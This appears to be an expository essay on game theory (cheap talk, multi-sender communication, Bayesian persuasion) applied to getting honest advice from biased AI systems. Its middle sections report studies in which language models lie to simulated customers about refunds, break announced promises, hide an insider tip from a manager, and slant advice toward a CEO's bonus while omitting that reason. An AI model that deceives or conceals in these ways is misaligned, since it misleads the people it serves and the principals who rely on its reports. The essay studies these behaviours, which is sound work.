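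The researchers nearly missed the pattern because of an error in their receiving program. It took the first number in each message and assumed a straight-line relation between that number and the state. This worked for bare numbers, but the new prompt changed the format, and the program then read "Interval 7" as 7 and a message placing the state between 0.51 and 0.74 as 0.51. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact seven-interval equilibrium in 80% of its messages, yet the program found only two intervals and an information score of 0.17. After the researchers wrote a separate reading rule for each message format, the score was 0.54, close to the equilibrium value of 0.53. They also searched the messages directly for correct intervals, which required no estimation.

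Switching to intervals raised the models' own losses in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. When the receiver has already learned to subtract the bias, the informant's loss is only *b*², or 0.0064 when *b* is 0.08, compared with 0.033 if the informant uses intervals.

### Honesty, naivety or the design of the test

The models' messages revealed nearly all their information, but that does not make the models honest. An informant with a preference for accuracy would send the state itself, especially after a prompt stressing honesty, and at the smallest bias almost none did. They were not clearly lying either, because the prompt did not specify that the message should describe the state. A bare "0.48" could be a claim that the state is 0.48 or a request for an action of 0.48.

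A partial dislike of lying could also explain the exaggeration, but it would be a strange coincidence for so many models to dislike lying to exactly the degree required. Suppose that lying lowers the informant's payoff by *k* times the square of the lie, and that the scale has no upper limit. In an equilibrium with full revelation, the informant then exaggerates by *b*/*k*. This equals *b* only if *k* is exactly 1, meaning that a false number lowers the informant's payoff as much as an equally large error in the action.

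A simpler explanation for the numbers is that the models treated the receiver as naive. If the receiver believes every message, the informant's best message is the state plus *b*. Economists describe such behaviour with *level-k* models, in which a player reasons only a few steps ahead. A typical version starts with people who tell the truth and believe what they hear. The language models behaved like an informant one step up, who exploits a believing receiver. A receiver one step above that discounts the informant's reports.

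People also reveal more than the theory predicts, and limited reasoning seems to be the main cause. In Lafky, Lai and Lim's *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (2022), senders saw a colour, blue or green, and sent a message to receivers. The payoffs were set so that in equilibrium the messages would carry no information and receivers would earn 50 points on average. Receivers actually earned 57.56. Senders who saw blue reported "Blue" 93% of the time. Those who saw green reported "Blue" 43% of the time but more often chose the vague message "Either", so "Either" nearly always meant green.

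To find out why, Lafky and colleagues put the players in teams of two and had teammates explain their reasoning to each other. Most senders chose the best message given what they expected receivers to do, but their expectations did not match the equilibrium. People's honesty in reporting dice rolls in a separate task predicted little about their honesty in the game. *Pinocchio's Pupil*, by Wang, Spezio and Camerer, also found that senders' eye movements over the payoffs fitted a level-*k* model.

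There is no comparable evidence about the models' expectations. Hasani Balyani and colleagues checked whether the models understood the payoffs, and the reasoning models correctly gave both parties' ideal actions in 41 of 45 tests. The researchers did not ask the models what they expected the receiver to do with a message, although that question would be easy to add.

The design of the test may explain much of the result. The prompt gave both *b* and the state as numbers, and adding them is an obvious thing to do. A model may also treat a stated payoff as an instruction. *Read, Then Shade?* (2026) has a design that could separate the effect of a payoff from that of an instruction, since it replaces the sentence about the model's payoff with one about a third party's goal and compares the reports. Most importantly, revealing the state gave the models a higher payoff against this receiver.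 Hasani Balyani and colleagues accept that their results do not show what the models would do if vagueness gave them a higher payoff.

### Models that gain from misleading someone

Other studies from 2026 put models in situations where a false or slanted report could succeed. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents. It counted only cases where the company owed the customer something, such as a refund to their card, and the model had shown in a neutral test that it knew this. The system prompt then gave the model a business reason to prefer another outcome, but didn't tell it to lie. Another model, GPT-5.1, judged whether the agent made a false claim.

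On average, the agents lied in about a quarter of these cases, and in about 69% when the prompt told them to deny the claim and invent an explanation. With only the business incentive, GPT-5.5 never lied, while Gemini 3.5 Flash lied in 36% to 39% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in more than half. Both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had added their bias to the state in the numerical game, so behaviour in that game is a poor predictor of whether a model will lie to a customer.

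The customers were simulated too, and the researchers varied how much these customers trusted the agent at the start. This hardly affected how often the agents lied, but the lies worked much more often on trusting customers. Among the 11 models that lied most, about 18% of lies succeeded with distrustful customers and 58% with trusting ones, who looked up the policy less often. Real customers may behave differently.

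Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, studied promises about actions instead of reports about facts. They told nine models that they had publicly announced a move in a game, such as volunteering for a burdensome task, and asked what they would actually do. The models broke the promise in 56.6% of scenarios on average. They did so 72.9% of the time when it would benefit them without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the time when it would benefit them but hurt the group. When they broke a promise, their written reasoning usually did not acknowledge it.

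These figures probably overstate how readily models would break promises of their own. The researchers assigned the promises and prompted the models to maximise their payout, without asking them to keep their word. Still, the study shows that a principal should not treat a model's announcement as a commitment.

Some models respond to whether the recipient can be misled, so naivety cannot explain everything. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a test in which a model has traded shares on a secret tip and must report to its manager. When the manager did not already know about the tip, the preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points stronger in a Gemma model and 13 points stronger in a Qwen model. A follow-up on the wording used to describe the manager's beliefs was inconclusive.

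A bias that nobody has stated may be the hardest to correct. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut its spending on research or marketing. The chief executive would earn a $250,000 bonus if profits reached a target, and the company was on course to either just reach the target or just miss it. Some models reported to the chief executive and others to the board or an outside auditor, and all had instructions to be objective.

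When the bonus was at risk, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the budget, compared with 4.3% for those reporting to the auditor. That difference is only weakly significant, but a follow-up gives stronger evidence. In it, the models all reported to the chief executive, and the extra cut was 12.2% when the bonus would go to the chief executive and 4.2% when it would go to another executive. Five of the eight models showed a clear increase in cuts when they reported to the chief executive, and the other three showed none.

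In one case, a model calculated in its private reasoning that ending a research programme would secure the bonus, then noted that the bonus should not drive the decision. In its message to the chief executive, it recommended ending the programme because of the risk of failure and did not mention the bonus.

A doctor could estimate a constant bias by comparing the doses Alder recommended in past cases with those that turned out to be best, then subtract the average gap from Alder's new recommendations. Results from So and Imas suggest the gap may not be constant. The models' advice did not change when the decision was about buying equipment, which could not affect the bonus. If Alder's bias likewise appeared only when its maker had something to gain, subtracting the average gap would correct too much in most cases and too little in the ones where the bias mattered.

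## Questioning several biased informants

Suppose the doctor asks Birch as well as Alder about the dose of drug A. Alder still favours 8 mg more than the best dose. Birch's sponsor sells less when patients take more of drug A, so Birch favours 8 mg less. For now, assume that both systems know the best dose exactly and that the doctor knows both biases. The doctor still cannot check either report, because both are cheap talk, but can now compare them.

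### Checking one report against another

The doctor asks both systems at the same time, so that neither sees the other's answer. If the reports match, the doctor prescribes the dose they recommend. If they differ, the doctor prescribes a dose that both systems dislike.

Suppose the best dose is 40 mg and Birch reports it. If Alder also reports 40 mg, the patient gets 40 mg, which is 8 mg below the dose Alder favours. If Alder reports 48 mg instead, the doctor sees that the reports differ and prescribes, say, 60 mg. That is 12 mg above the dose Alder favours, so Alder does worse by lying.

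The doctor does not know which system lied, so the same response has to deter both. If the best dose was really 48 mg and Birch understated it, Birch would favour 40 mg, and a dose of 60 mg would be much further from 40 mg than the 48 mg an honest report would have produced. If the best dose is 40 mg, Alder gains from any dose between 40 and 56 mg. If it is 48 mg, Birch gains from any dose between 32 and 48 mg. The doctor needs a dose outside both ranges, and one always exists because each range is 16 mg wide and the scale is 100 mg long. Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proves that two informants with opposite biases can fully reveal a single quantity only if the scale is at least twice as long as the sum of their biases, which here means 32 mg.

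A simpler rule works when both biases point the same way. Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a second system that also favours a dose 8 mg too high, and the doctor prescribes the lower of the two reported doses. If one system reports the truth, the other cannot raise the dose by exaggerating, and understating would move the dose further from the one it favours. Truthful reports are therefore an equilibrium, but the two systems could still raise the dose by agreeing to exaggerate together.

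### Why the threat may not be credible

To deter lies, the doctor must be willing to prescribe 60 mg after hearing 48 and 40. A doctor who could commit to a harmful response in advance could do this easily. In cheap talk, the doctor does whatever seems best after hearing the reports, so the threat works only if a mismatch convinces the doctor that 60 mg is best. This belief is consistent with Bayes' rule, because the reports never differ in the equilibrium and the rule does not restrict beliefs after a zero-probability event. But 60 mg would be an odd conclusion to draw from reports of 48 and 40, and Battaglini does not regard such equilibria as plausible.

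Battaglini tests them by giving each system a small chance of misreading the evidence and seeing a random dose. Reports can then differ by accident. If they are 48 and 40, one system has probably made a mistake, but it could be either, so the doctor's best estimate is about 44. Alder, which is biased toward a higher dose, can therefore raise the dose from 40 to 44 by reporting 48. Battaglini proves that truthful reports about a single quantity fail this test, whatever the directions of the biases and however rare the mistakes.

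Cross-checking therefore works only if the informants have identical knowledge. Language models are far from meeting this condition, since even one model can answer the same question differently on two attempts. A doctor who punished every mismatch would mostly be punishing honest differences, which would harm the patient.

### Asking one after the other

In *A model of expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan study the case where the second informant hears the first one's report before giving its own. They prove that no equilibrium in this case reveals all the informants' information. Consulting both informants is always better than consulting one if their biases are opposite, but never better if they are biased in the same direction.

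The rule of prescribing the lower report can fail when both informants have the same bias. If the best dose is 40 mg, Alder can report 48 mg. The pharmacy's system, which also favours 48 mg, receives this report and repeats it, so the lower report is 8 mg too high.

A second informant with the opposite bias can help because each system is believable when its report goes against its own interest. Suppose Alder reports whether the best dose is below 22.7 mg. If Alder reports that it is not, Birch then reports whether it is above 77.3 mg. The doctor prescribes the middle of the remaining range.

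| Reports | Where the best dose lies | What the doctor prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| Alder: low | 0 to 22.7 mg | 11.3 mg |
| Alder: not low; Birch: not high | 22.7 to 77.3 mg | 50 mg |
| Alder: not low; Birch: high | 77.3 to 100 mg | 88.7 mg |

At the lower boundary, Alder favours 30.7 mg, halfway between 11.3 and 50, so it has no reason to shift the boundary. Birch likewise has no reason to shift the upper boundary, where it favours 69.3 mg, halfway between 50 and 88.7. The typical miss is about 12 mg, compared with 16 mg in the best equilibrium with Alder alone.

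That is an improvement, but the doctor could do better by letting Alder choose the dose, which would always be 8 mg too high. *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders* (Ambrus and Lu, 2013) cites a result by Dessein that letting a single expert decide can be better than consulting that expert if the bias is small. For a principal who wants to keep control of the decision, it therefore matters whether several informants can get close to full revelation.

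Krishna and Morgan found that experts with opposite biases can reveal everything in a longer debate that allows rebuttals. Their case for choosing opposed experts also assumes that both know the state perfectly. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) describes a model by Austen-Smith in which two experts each have an imperfect yes-or-no signal. In that model, the experts reveal more when they report in turn than when they report at the same time, and it makes little difference whether their biases are alike or opposed.

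### Believing each informant about a different quantity

The doctor has a much better chance of learning the truth if there are two things to decide. Suppose a patient needs both drugs, and the best doses are 40 mg of A and 30 mg of B. Alder favours 8 mg too much of A and Birch favours 8 mg too much of B, but neither is biased about the other drug. The doctor asks Birch for the dose of A and Alder for the dose of B, and follows both answers.

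If Birch reports 40 mg of A, Alder cannot change that dose, although it would prefer 48 mg. Alder's report affects only the dose of B, where it wants what the doctor wants. Its loss is (40 − 48)² plus the squared error in the dose of B, and it can reduce only the second part, by reporting the correct dose, 30. The same reasoning applies to Birch, so the doctor learns both doses exactly.

The method also works when an informant is biased about both quantities. Suppose Birch favours 8 mg too much of each drug, while Alder is still biased only about A. The doctor asks Birch for the dose of A and Alder for the total of the two doses. They report 40 mg and 70 mg, so the dose of B must be 30 mg. With A fixed at 40 mg, Alder's report can change only the dose of B, about which Alder is unbiased. With the total fixed at 70 mg, Birch can add 1 mg of one drug only by removing 1 mg of the other, and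 since it wants 8 mg more of both, the exchange leaves it slightly worse off.

Each bias can be drawn as an arrow on a chart with the dose of A on one axis and the dose of B on the other. The principal asks each informant how far the state lies along the *other* informant's arrow. Each informant can then move the outcome only at right angles to its own arrow, where it has nothing to gain. When losses are squared distances, this works as long as the two arrows do not lie along the same line (that is, they are linearly independent). If they point in the same or exactly opposite directions, the doctor again faces the problem of a single dose.

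The size of the biases does not matter here, although it does with one informant and one quantity. Even if Alder favoured 80 mg too much of A, its report about B would still be truthful. Battaglini (2002), the published version of the paper, concludes that full revelation is generally possible with more than one informant and more than one quantity, however large the conflict of interest.

This equilibrium also avoids the weakness of cross-checking. The two reports are about different things, so they cannot contradict each other and the doctor never has to carry out a threat. If Birch misreads a trial, the doctor gets the dose of A wrong, but Alder still has no reason to lie about B. Battaglini also shows that, with squared losses, at least one of the two informants would gain by breaking a secret agreement between them.

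The doctor does need to know the directions of the biases. If Alder also favoured 2 mg too little of drug B, perhaps because its sponsor competes with B, it would report 28 mg instead of 30, and the doctor could not tell. *Revelation in multisender cheap talk* (2019) examines principals who are unsure of the biases and can choose only from a restricted set of policies. It proves that wherever full revelation is possible, there is also a fully revealing equilibrium robust to this uncertainty. The proof relies on choosing a suitable response to incompatible reports, so the result again depends on whether the principal would really respond that way.

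Battaglini's real-world example is the 1977 US House debate over the Clean Air Act. Supporters of tighter rules presented evidence almost entirely about health and the environment, while opponents, including the car industry, talked about unemployment. The two sides did divide up the subject, but each seems to have argued about the issue on which it had the most at stake. In the theory, the listener relies on each side for the other's issue.

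### Linked quantities

The right doses of two drugs are usually related. Heavier patients may need more of both, for example, so the doctor can learn about one dose from the other. Suppose Alder is the only informant. If it reports a high dose of B, the doctor will infer that the patient probably needs more of A too. Alder can exploit this by exaggerating the dose of B, even though it does not care about B. In *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Gilat Levy (not the Levy who wrote about novices and experts) and Razin prove that, when the conflict of interest is large enough, a single informant can convey nothing except under very special assumptions.

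Battaglini's construction avoids this problem because the doctor already knows the exact dose of A from Birch and so doesn't need an indirect clue about it. Levy and Razin point out that this works only if both informants know exactly the same thing. If Birch's estimate of A might be slightly off, a sensible doctor would combine it with whatever the dose of B implies about A.

Suppose each extra milligram that Alder reports for B leads the doctor to add 0.2 mg of A. Alder then does best by overstating B by about 1.5 mg if its bias is 8 mg, and by about 15 mg if its bias is 80 mg. The size of the bias, which made no difference before, now matters. Levy and Razin's 2007 comment, *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, shows that links of this kind limit how much informants can communicate.

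The doctor can reduce the problem by choosing questions whose answers are nearly unrelated, or by using informants who know the quantity they report very accurately. Both help because they give the doctor less reason to use one answer to judge the other.

### Combinations that cannot occur

*Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) raises a different difficulty. In its example, a policymaker must divide a fixed budget among education, the military and health care. A left-wing analyst is biased towards education and a right-wing analyst towards the military. Under Battaglini's method, the policymaker would take the education figure from the right-wing analyst and the military figure from the left-wing one, and spend the rest on health care.

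Suppose the best division is 40% for education, 50% for the military and 10% for health. If the left-wing analyst truthfully reports 50% and the right-wing analyst reports 60%, the reports add up to 110% of the budget. They cannot both be true, so the policymaker needs a way to respond that does not reward either analyst for lying.

Spending everything on health would deter both analysts, however strong their biases, because it is the worst corner of the budget for each of them. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that when biases are very large, full revelation is possible only if a single possible state lies as far as possible in the direction opposite to each bias. The all-health corner of the budget triangle is such a state. If the possible states formed a disc, or any other shape with a smooth edge, no such state would exist unless the two biases had exactly the same direction. Full revelation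 is possible for any shape when the biases are small enough that their lengths add up to no more than half the greatest distance between two possible states.

But the policymaker would again have to hold the strange belief that reports of high needs for both education and the military mean that neither needs any money. Ambrus and Takahashi therefore consider equilibria in which reports that nearly match lead to nearly the same action as matching reports. If there are two quantities and the set of their possible values has a smooth edge, full revelation is then impossible unless the biases share a direction, however small the biases are. Under mild conditions, informants can still convey a useful amount even with enormous biases, as long as their biases are not completely opposed.

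The doctor avoids this difficulty if each drug has its own maximum dose, because every pair of answers within those limits is then possible. The difficulty returns if the combined dose must stay within some limit, as when both drugs strain the liver.

### Splitting one quantity into two

Rare mistakes ruled out truthful reports about a single dose. Ambrus and Lu show that the principal can still come very close to full revelation by asking each informant for a different piece of the answer, neither of which is much use alone.

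In a version for whole doses from 0 to 99 mg, the doctor asks Alder for the last digit of the best dose, and asks Birch to add the dose's two digits and report the last digit of the sum. If the best dose is 47 mg, Alder reports 7 and Birch reports 1, since 4 + 7 = 11. Only one dose on the scale fits both answers.

Suppose Alder's bias is 3 mg, so it favours 50 mg. If it reports 8 instead of 7, the only dose that fits is 38 mg. If it reports 6, the dose becomes 56 mg. No lie by either system can change the dose by less than 9 mg, so a system that wants a change of only 3 mg does better by reporting the truth. Every pair of answers fits some possible dose, so the doctor never has to interpret a contradiction or threaten anyone.

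The scale must be long compared with the biases. With a bias of 8 mg, Alder would favour 55 mg and lie to get 56. Ambrus and Lu prove that on a large enough scale the principal can get as close to full revelation as desired, if the informants almost always observe the state correctly.

The method is much more fragile when informants are often slightly wrong. If Alder reads the evidence as 47 mg and Birch reads it as 48, they report 7 and 2, and the doctor prescribes 57 mg. Two AI systems estimating a dose from the same trials would probably differ in this way. For such errors, Ambrus and Lu propose having an impartial mediator collect the reports or, under stricter conditions, adding a second round of messages.

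Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, asks which equilibria survive a broad range of beliefs about the informants' errors. The surviving equilibria divide the scale into intervals, as with one informant, and never reveal everything, even on a very long scale. The earlier equilibrium in which Alder could report a low dose and Birch a high one has this interval form. The best informants to consult are those with small and opposite biases. For a doctor who knows little about how the systems make mistakes, Lu's result is probably a better guide than the digit scheme.

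### When exaggeration has a price

The informants so far faced no penalty for lying. Adding one changes what they report, as it does with a single informant. Vaccari (2023), in *Competition in costly talk*, analyses two informants with opposite interests who face larger penalties for bigger lies, while the principal chooses between two options. In the doctor's case, the options are drugs A and B, and the state is a number measuring how much better A is than B, negative if B is better. Both systems know this number, and each reports a number to the doctor.

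In some equilibria, the doctor always chooses the right drug, but Vaccari finds that these equilibria depend on implausible beliefs. The doctor would have to interpret certain unexpected reports as coming from an informant that had deliberately harmed itself. These equilibria also fail Battaglini's test of rare mistakes.

In the equilibria that survive, each informant sometimes reports the truth and sometimes exaggerates in its own favour. When the reports point to different drugs, the doctor knows that at least one is false but cannot always tell which. If the two informants face similar costs and stakes, the doctor does best to follow the more extreme report. For example, if Alder reports +30 and Birch reports −20, the doctor prescribes A, though this is sometimes the wrong choice. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, adds that both informants always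 report truthfully when one option is far better than the other, so mistakes occur in the closer cases.

The result depends on the principal having only two options. Vaccari contrasts it with a model by Emons and Fluet in which the principal can choose any number. In that model, the informants exaggerate in opposite directions, but the principal can still infer the truth from their reports, and this full revelation is robust. A penalty for exaggeration may therefore help the doctor more in setting a dose than in choosing a drug.

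### Cross-checking in place of commitment

With cheap talk, Alder could not commit to honest reports, even though it would have gained by doing so. *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou, 2021) shows that a second informant can solve this problem. In its model, two experts with identical interests each choose what test to run. Everyone sees which tests the experts chose, but only they see the results, which they then report.

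In an example from Atakan and colleagues, the principal initially puts the probability of one of two states at 45%. The experts would most like a test that moves this belief to either 30% or 60%, with equal chances. A single expert could not use this test, because it would misreport either result. If two experts run the same test, their results must be identical, so a mismatch between their reports means that someone lied. After a mismatch, the principal settles on a belief of 40% and takes a compromise action that the experts like less than the outcome of honest reporting, whichever result they saw. Neither expert therefore gains by lying alone, and both do as well as they would if they could commit to telling the truth.

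Shared information made agreement between honest systems less informative, but it helps here because it makes a mismatch more revealing. A mismatch still does not show which expert lied, so the doctor must find one response that punishes both. Atakan and colleagues prove that such a response always exists for the test the experts like best. It may not exist for other tests, and in their example it does not exist for a test that would reveal the state completely.

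The experts therefore gain the most, since they choose a test that suits them and cross-checking makes their reports about it believable. Atakan and colleagues show that the principal also gains in some equilibrium if the experts' favourite test would be informative for at least one prior belief. If the test would be uninformative whatever the prior belief, the principal gains nothing from the second expert. For example, two systems funded by the maker of drug A might report truthfully on an analysis that the maker chose because it left out the most important comparison.

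### Experiments with people

Laboratory experiments have had mixed results on whether a second informant helps. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024), in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, had 192 students play a game in groups of three for 30 rounds, with new groups each round. A computer drew a number between −100 and 100, usually near zero, and showed it to two senders. The third player, the decision maker, guessed whether it was positive ("Black") or negative ("Red") and earned 600 points for a correct guess and 200 for a wrong one. One sender earned 800 points more if the decision maker chose Black, and the other earned 800 more for Red. A sender who lied lost about 8.3 points for each unit of difference between the reported number and the true one.

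In half of the comparison only the sender who favoured Black could report, and in the other half both senders could. Decision makers guessed wrong 27.8% of the time with one sender and 26.0% with two, and Albertazzi and colleagues conclude that competition did not improve decisions. Reports were exactly truthful 56.5% of the time with one sender and 49.2% with two. The senders together spent about twice as much on lies when both could report, which left them worse off.

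When both senders reported numbers of the same sign, decision makers followed them about 98% of the time. This makes sense, because one sender was then reporting against its own interest. When each sender's report favoured its own colour, decision makers chose Red 51% of the time, which is close to chance.

In theory, the decision makers could have avoided every mistake, even with one sender, because full revelation was an equilibrium of the game. A sender who lies by more than 96 units loses more than the 800 points the lie could gain. If decision makers chose Black only after a report of at least 96, a sender who saw a negative number could not profit by lying, while one who saw a positive number would accept the penalty for exaggerating up to 96. The players did not reach this equilibrium, and decision makers chose Black about 80% of the time after a positive report of any size.

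Albertazzi and colleagues also review earlier experiments without lying costs. Two studies of a single quantity, one with simultaneous reports and one with sequential reports, found that a second expert did not lead to better-informed decisions. A third found close to full revelation when the senders reported at the same time and each knew only its own bias.

Results are more encouraging when there are two quantities. *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) used a small version of Battaglini's model. The state had two parts, left or right and up or down, and all four combinations were equally likely. The players disagreed about the best overall action, but in most games one sender shared the receiver's interest in getting left or right correct, and the other shared it for up or down. The experiment compared eight games that differed in the number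 of senders, the messages they could send and how closely their interests matched the receiver's.

Receivers generally identified the state more often with two senders than with one. Two senders helped most when each could report only on the part of the state where it was trustworthy. Receivers then followed the reports almost every time, and senders told the truth significantly more often than when they could comment on both parts. A hospital could likewise ask each AI system only the question on which it has no stake, instead of asking for a full recommendation and ignoring the part on which it does.

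Lai and colleagues also studied the problem of impossible combinations by removing one of the four states, so that two reports could together point to a state that did not exist. Senders followed the fully revealing equilibrium less often in this game. When receivers got an impossible pair of reports, they did not respond in the way needed to deter lies. Battaglini and others' doubts about strange beliefs therefore seem to apply to real people. In an experiment by Vespa and Wilson, with a larger set of states arranged on circles, senders tended to exaggerate and usually revealed only part of what they knew.

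All of these experiments used human players. The numerical test in which language models mostly reported the state plus their bias had only one informant at a time, so it does not show how two opposed models would behave. If they kept the same habit, the doctor could average their reports. With a best dose of 40 mg, Alder would report 48 and Birch 32, and the average would be right. But a provider that learned of this rule could do better by having Alder report 64, which would raise the average to 48. Birch's best reply would be to report 0, and Alder's best reply to that would be 96. Birch could go no lower, so the doctor would prescribe 48 mg, the dose that Alder's bias favours.

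## Competition between informants whose policies are fixed in advance

A provider that deploys a model with fixed weights commits to applying the same reporting policy to every patient, which cheap talk rules out. The policy may still be slanted, but doctors who know it can work out how far to trust each report, and the provider has to allow for this when it designs the model. Economists call this kind of problem *information design* or Bayesian persuasion.

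### The prosecutor's investigation

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduces the subject with a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, and so convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order, but must report the full result honestly.

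An investigation that always uncovered the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a test that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. After an incriminating result, the chance of guilt is 30/60, so the judge convicts. The judge convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor chose the test to get convictions.

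Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's updated beliefs average out to the prior. Here the judge puts the probability of guilt at 50% in 60% of cases and at zero in the other 40%, which averages to the prior of 30%. The prosecutor can choose any distribution of beliefs with that average. An acquittal is equally bad for the prosecutor whether the judge is certain of innocence or only leans towards it, so the best plan makes the judge certain of innocence when acquitting and barely willing to convict in the remaining cases.

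The judge gains nothing from this investigation. It leads to 70 correct verdicts (40 acquittals and 30 convictions), the same number as acquitting everyone. The same could happen to the doctor. If drug A is better for one patient in three, the maker of A does best with a model that recommends A whenever A is better and half the time when B is better. The doctor would then prescribe A to two thirds of patients and be right no more often than if they prescribed B to everyone.

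A single biased informant can be somewhat more useful when there are several things to learn. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) study a user who guesses the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions, advised by an AI system whose goal is to get as many "yes" guesses as possible. When the AI system uses the policy that is best for it, the user gains at most half of what full information would add. If the answers are independent, the user gains nothing.

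### Adding a defence lawyer

Now suppose that a defence lawyer, who wants acquittals as much as the prosecutor wants convictions, can order tests too. The prosecutor's test leads the judge to convict 60 defendants, half of them innocent. The defence can order a conclusive test for those 60 and win 30 acquittals. In general, if the judge would convict or acquit despite some doubt, the losing side gains by resolving the doubt, so the only stable outcome is that the judge learns the truth.

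*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) extends this reasoning to any number of informants with any interests. Each informant chooses a test, sees the result privately and, unlike in cheap talk, can prove it to the principal. An informant can add to what the others reveal but cannot remove any of it, so an outcome is an equilibrium only if no informant would gain by revealing more.

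"Competition in Persuasion" (Gentzkow and Kamenica) considers three ways of increasing competition: adding informants, making their interests less alike, and having them act separately instead of together. None of these makes the set of equilibrium outcomes less informative, but each may leave it unchanged. For example, adding a second prosecutor may not help the judge, because neither prosecutor would gain by revealing more than one prosecutor would reveal alone.

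The judge might learn everything even from two prosecutors. If both revealed everything, neither could hide anything by changing policy alone, so this is also an equilibrium. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, show that full revelation is always an equilibrium in their model of directly opposed informants. Opposition is valuable because it can rule out the uninformative equilibria. But Ravindran and Cui prove this under a condition that, as Collina and colleagues point out, can hold only if the principal has a different best action in every state. The condition fails if, for example, the doctor would prescribe drug A whether it was slightly or much better.

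These results also assume that tests are free and that every informant can run any test. Birch can expose a slanted summary only if it can access the evidence that Alder left out. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (Au and Kawai, 2020) presents a model in which each informant instead discloses information about the quality of its own proposal, and the principal picks one proposal. Informants disclose more as their number grows, but they disclose everything only in the limit of infinitely many informants.

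Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, had people play the game in a laboratory with one sender and with two competing senders who revealed information publicly, one after the other. Single senders chose noisy tests, as the theory predicts, and receivers followed their suggestions. Two competing senders revealed more in total than one.

### Biased goals that average out

AI providers are rarely exact opponents, and Collina and colleagues' model allows informants to share some goals. Each provider first commits to a rule for how its AI model converses. The principal learns these rules, decides how to question the AI models, talks to all of them privately and then acts. The AI models all have the same information, which the principal lacks, and the principal may also have private information.

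Each party's utility is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good an outcome is for that party. Write *u* for the principal's utility and *U*ᵢ for that of informant *i*. Both depend on the action, *a*, and the state, *y*. The main assumption is that some weighted mix of the informants' utilities comes close to the principal's. There must be weights *w*ᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c* such that, for every action and state,

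|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε

The constant adds the same amount to every outcome, so it does not change which one a party prefers. The error ε measures how far the best mix is from the principal's goals in the worst case. It can be zero even if every informant is badly biased.

Suppose the better drug is worth 0.70 to the doctor and the worse one 0.64. Alder's utility is the doctor's plus a bonus of 0.1 if the doctor prescribes A. Birch's is the same, except that the bonus is for prescribing B.

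| Utility | A better, A prescribed | A better, B prescribed | B better, A prescribed | B better, B prescribed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Alder | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Birch | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Average of Alder and Birch | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

Alder prefers A and Birch prefers B, even when the other option is better. But the average of their utilities is always exactly 0.05 above the doctor's utility, so *c* is −0.05 and ε is zero. Unequal bonuses can also cancel. If Birch's bonus were 0.2, weights of two thirds for Alder and one third for Birch would balance them. The doctor doesn't need to know these weights, because the theorem requires only that they exist.

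### Why the principal does well in every equilibrium

Collina and colleagues prove that the principal gets at least *V* − 2ε in every equilibrium, where *V* is the expected utility the principal would get from a single, perfectly aligned informant.

Take any equilibrium and imagine that one informant switches to the policy a perfectly aligned informant would use. The principal could ignore the others and listen only to that one, so the switch would give the principal at least *V*. In equilibrium, however, no informant gains by switching. Writing E for expected values, this means that for every informant

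E(*U*ᵢ after the switch) ≤ E(*U*ᵢ in equilibrium)

The next step requires the outcome after the switch to be the same whichever informant makes it. This holds if an aligned informant could tell the principal enough to identify the best action, since the principal would then take that action whoever supplied the information. Multiplying each inequality by the informant's weight and adding them up gives

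E(Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ after the switch) ≤ E(Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ in equilibrium)

The mix is always within ε of *u* − *c*. The left side is therefore at least *V* − *c* − ε, and the right side is at most E(*u* in equilibrium) − *c* + ε. The constants cancel, leaving

E(*u* in equilibrium) ≥ *V* − 2ε

If the principal were doing badly, an honest policy would raise the weighted average of the informants' utilities. At least one informant would then gain by adopting it, so the informants' original policies could not have been an equilibrium.

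Suppose that A is better for 60% of patients. If Alder and Birch both revealed nothing, the doctor would prescribe A to everyone and get 0.676 on average. Birch could raise its own expected utility from 0.676 to 0.74 by revealing which patients need B. Alder cannot undo this, so the doctor gets the full 0.70.

If Birch also has a bonus of 0.1 for A, every mix of the two includes that bonus. The best constant is still −0.05, but the mix is 0.05 too high whenever the doctor prescribes A and 0.05 too low whenever the doctor prescribes B. So ε is 0.05, and the theorem guarantees only 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. This guarantee is uninformative, because even prescribing the worse drug every time would give 0.64. Silence is then an equilibrium, since each system's expected utility is 0.776 if the doctor always prescribes A and 0.76 if the doctor learns the truth.

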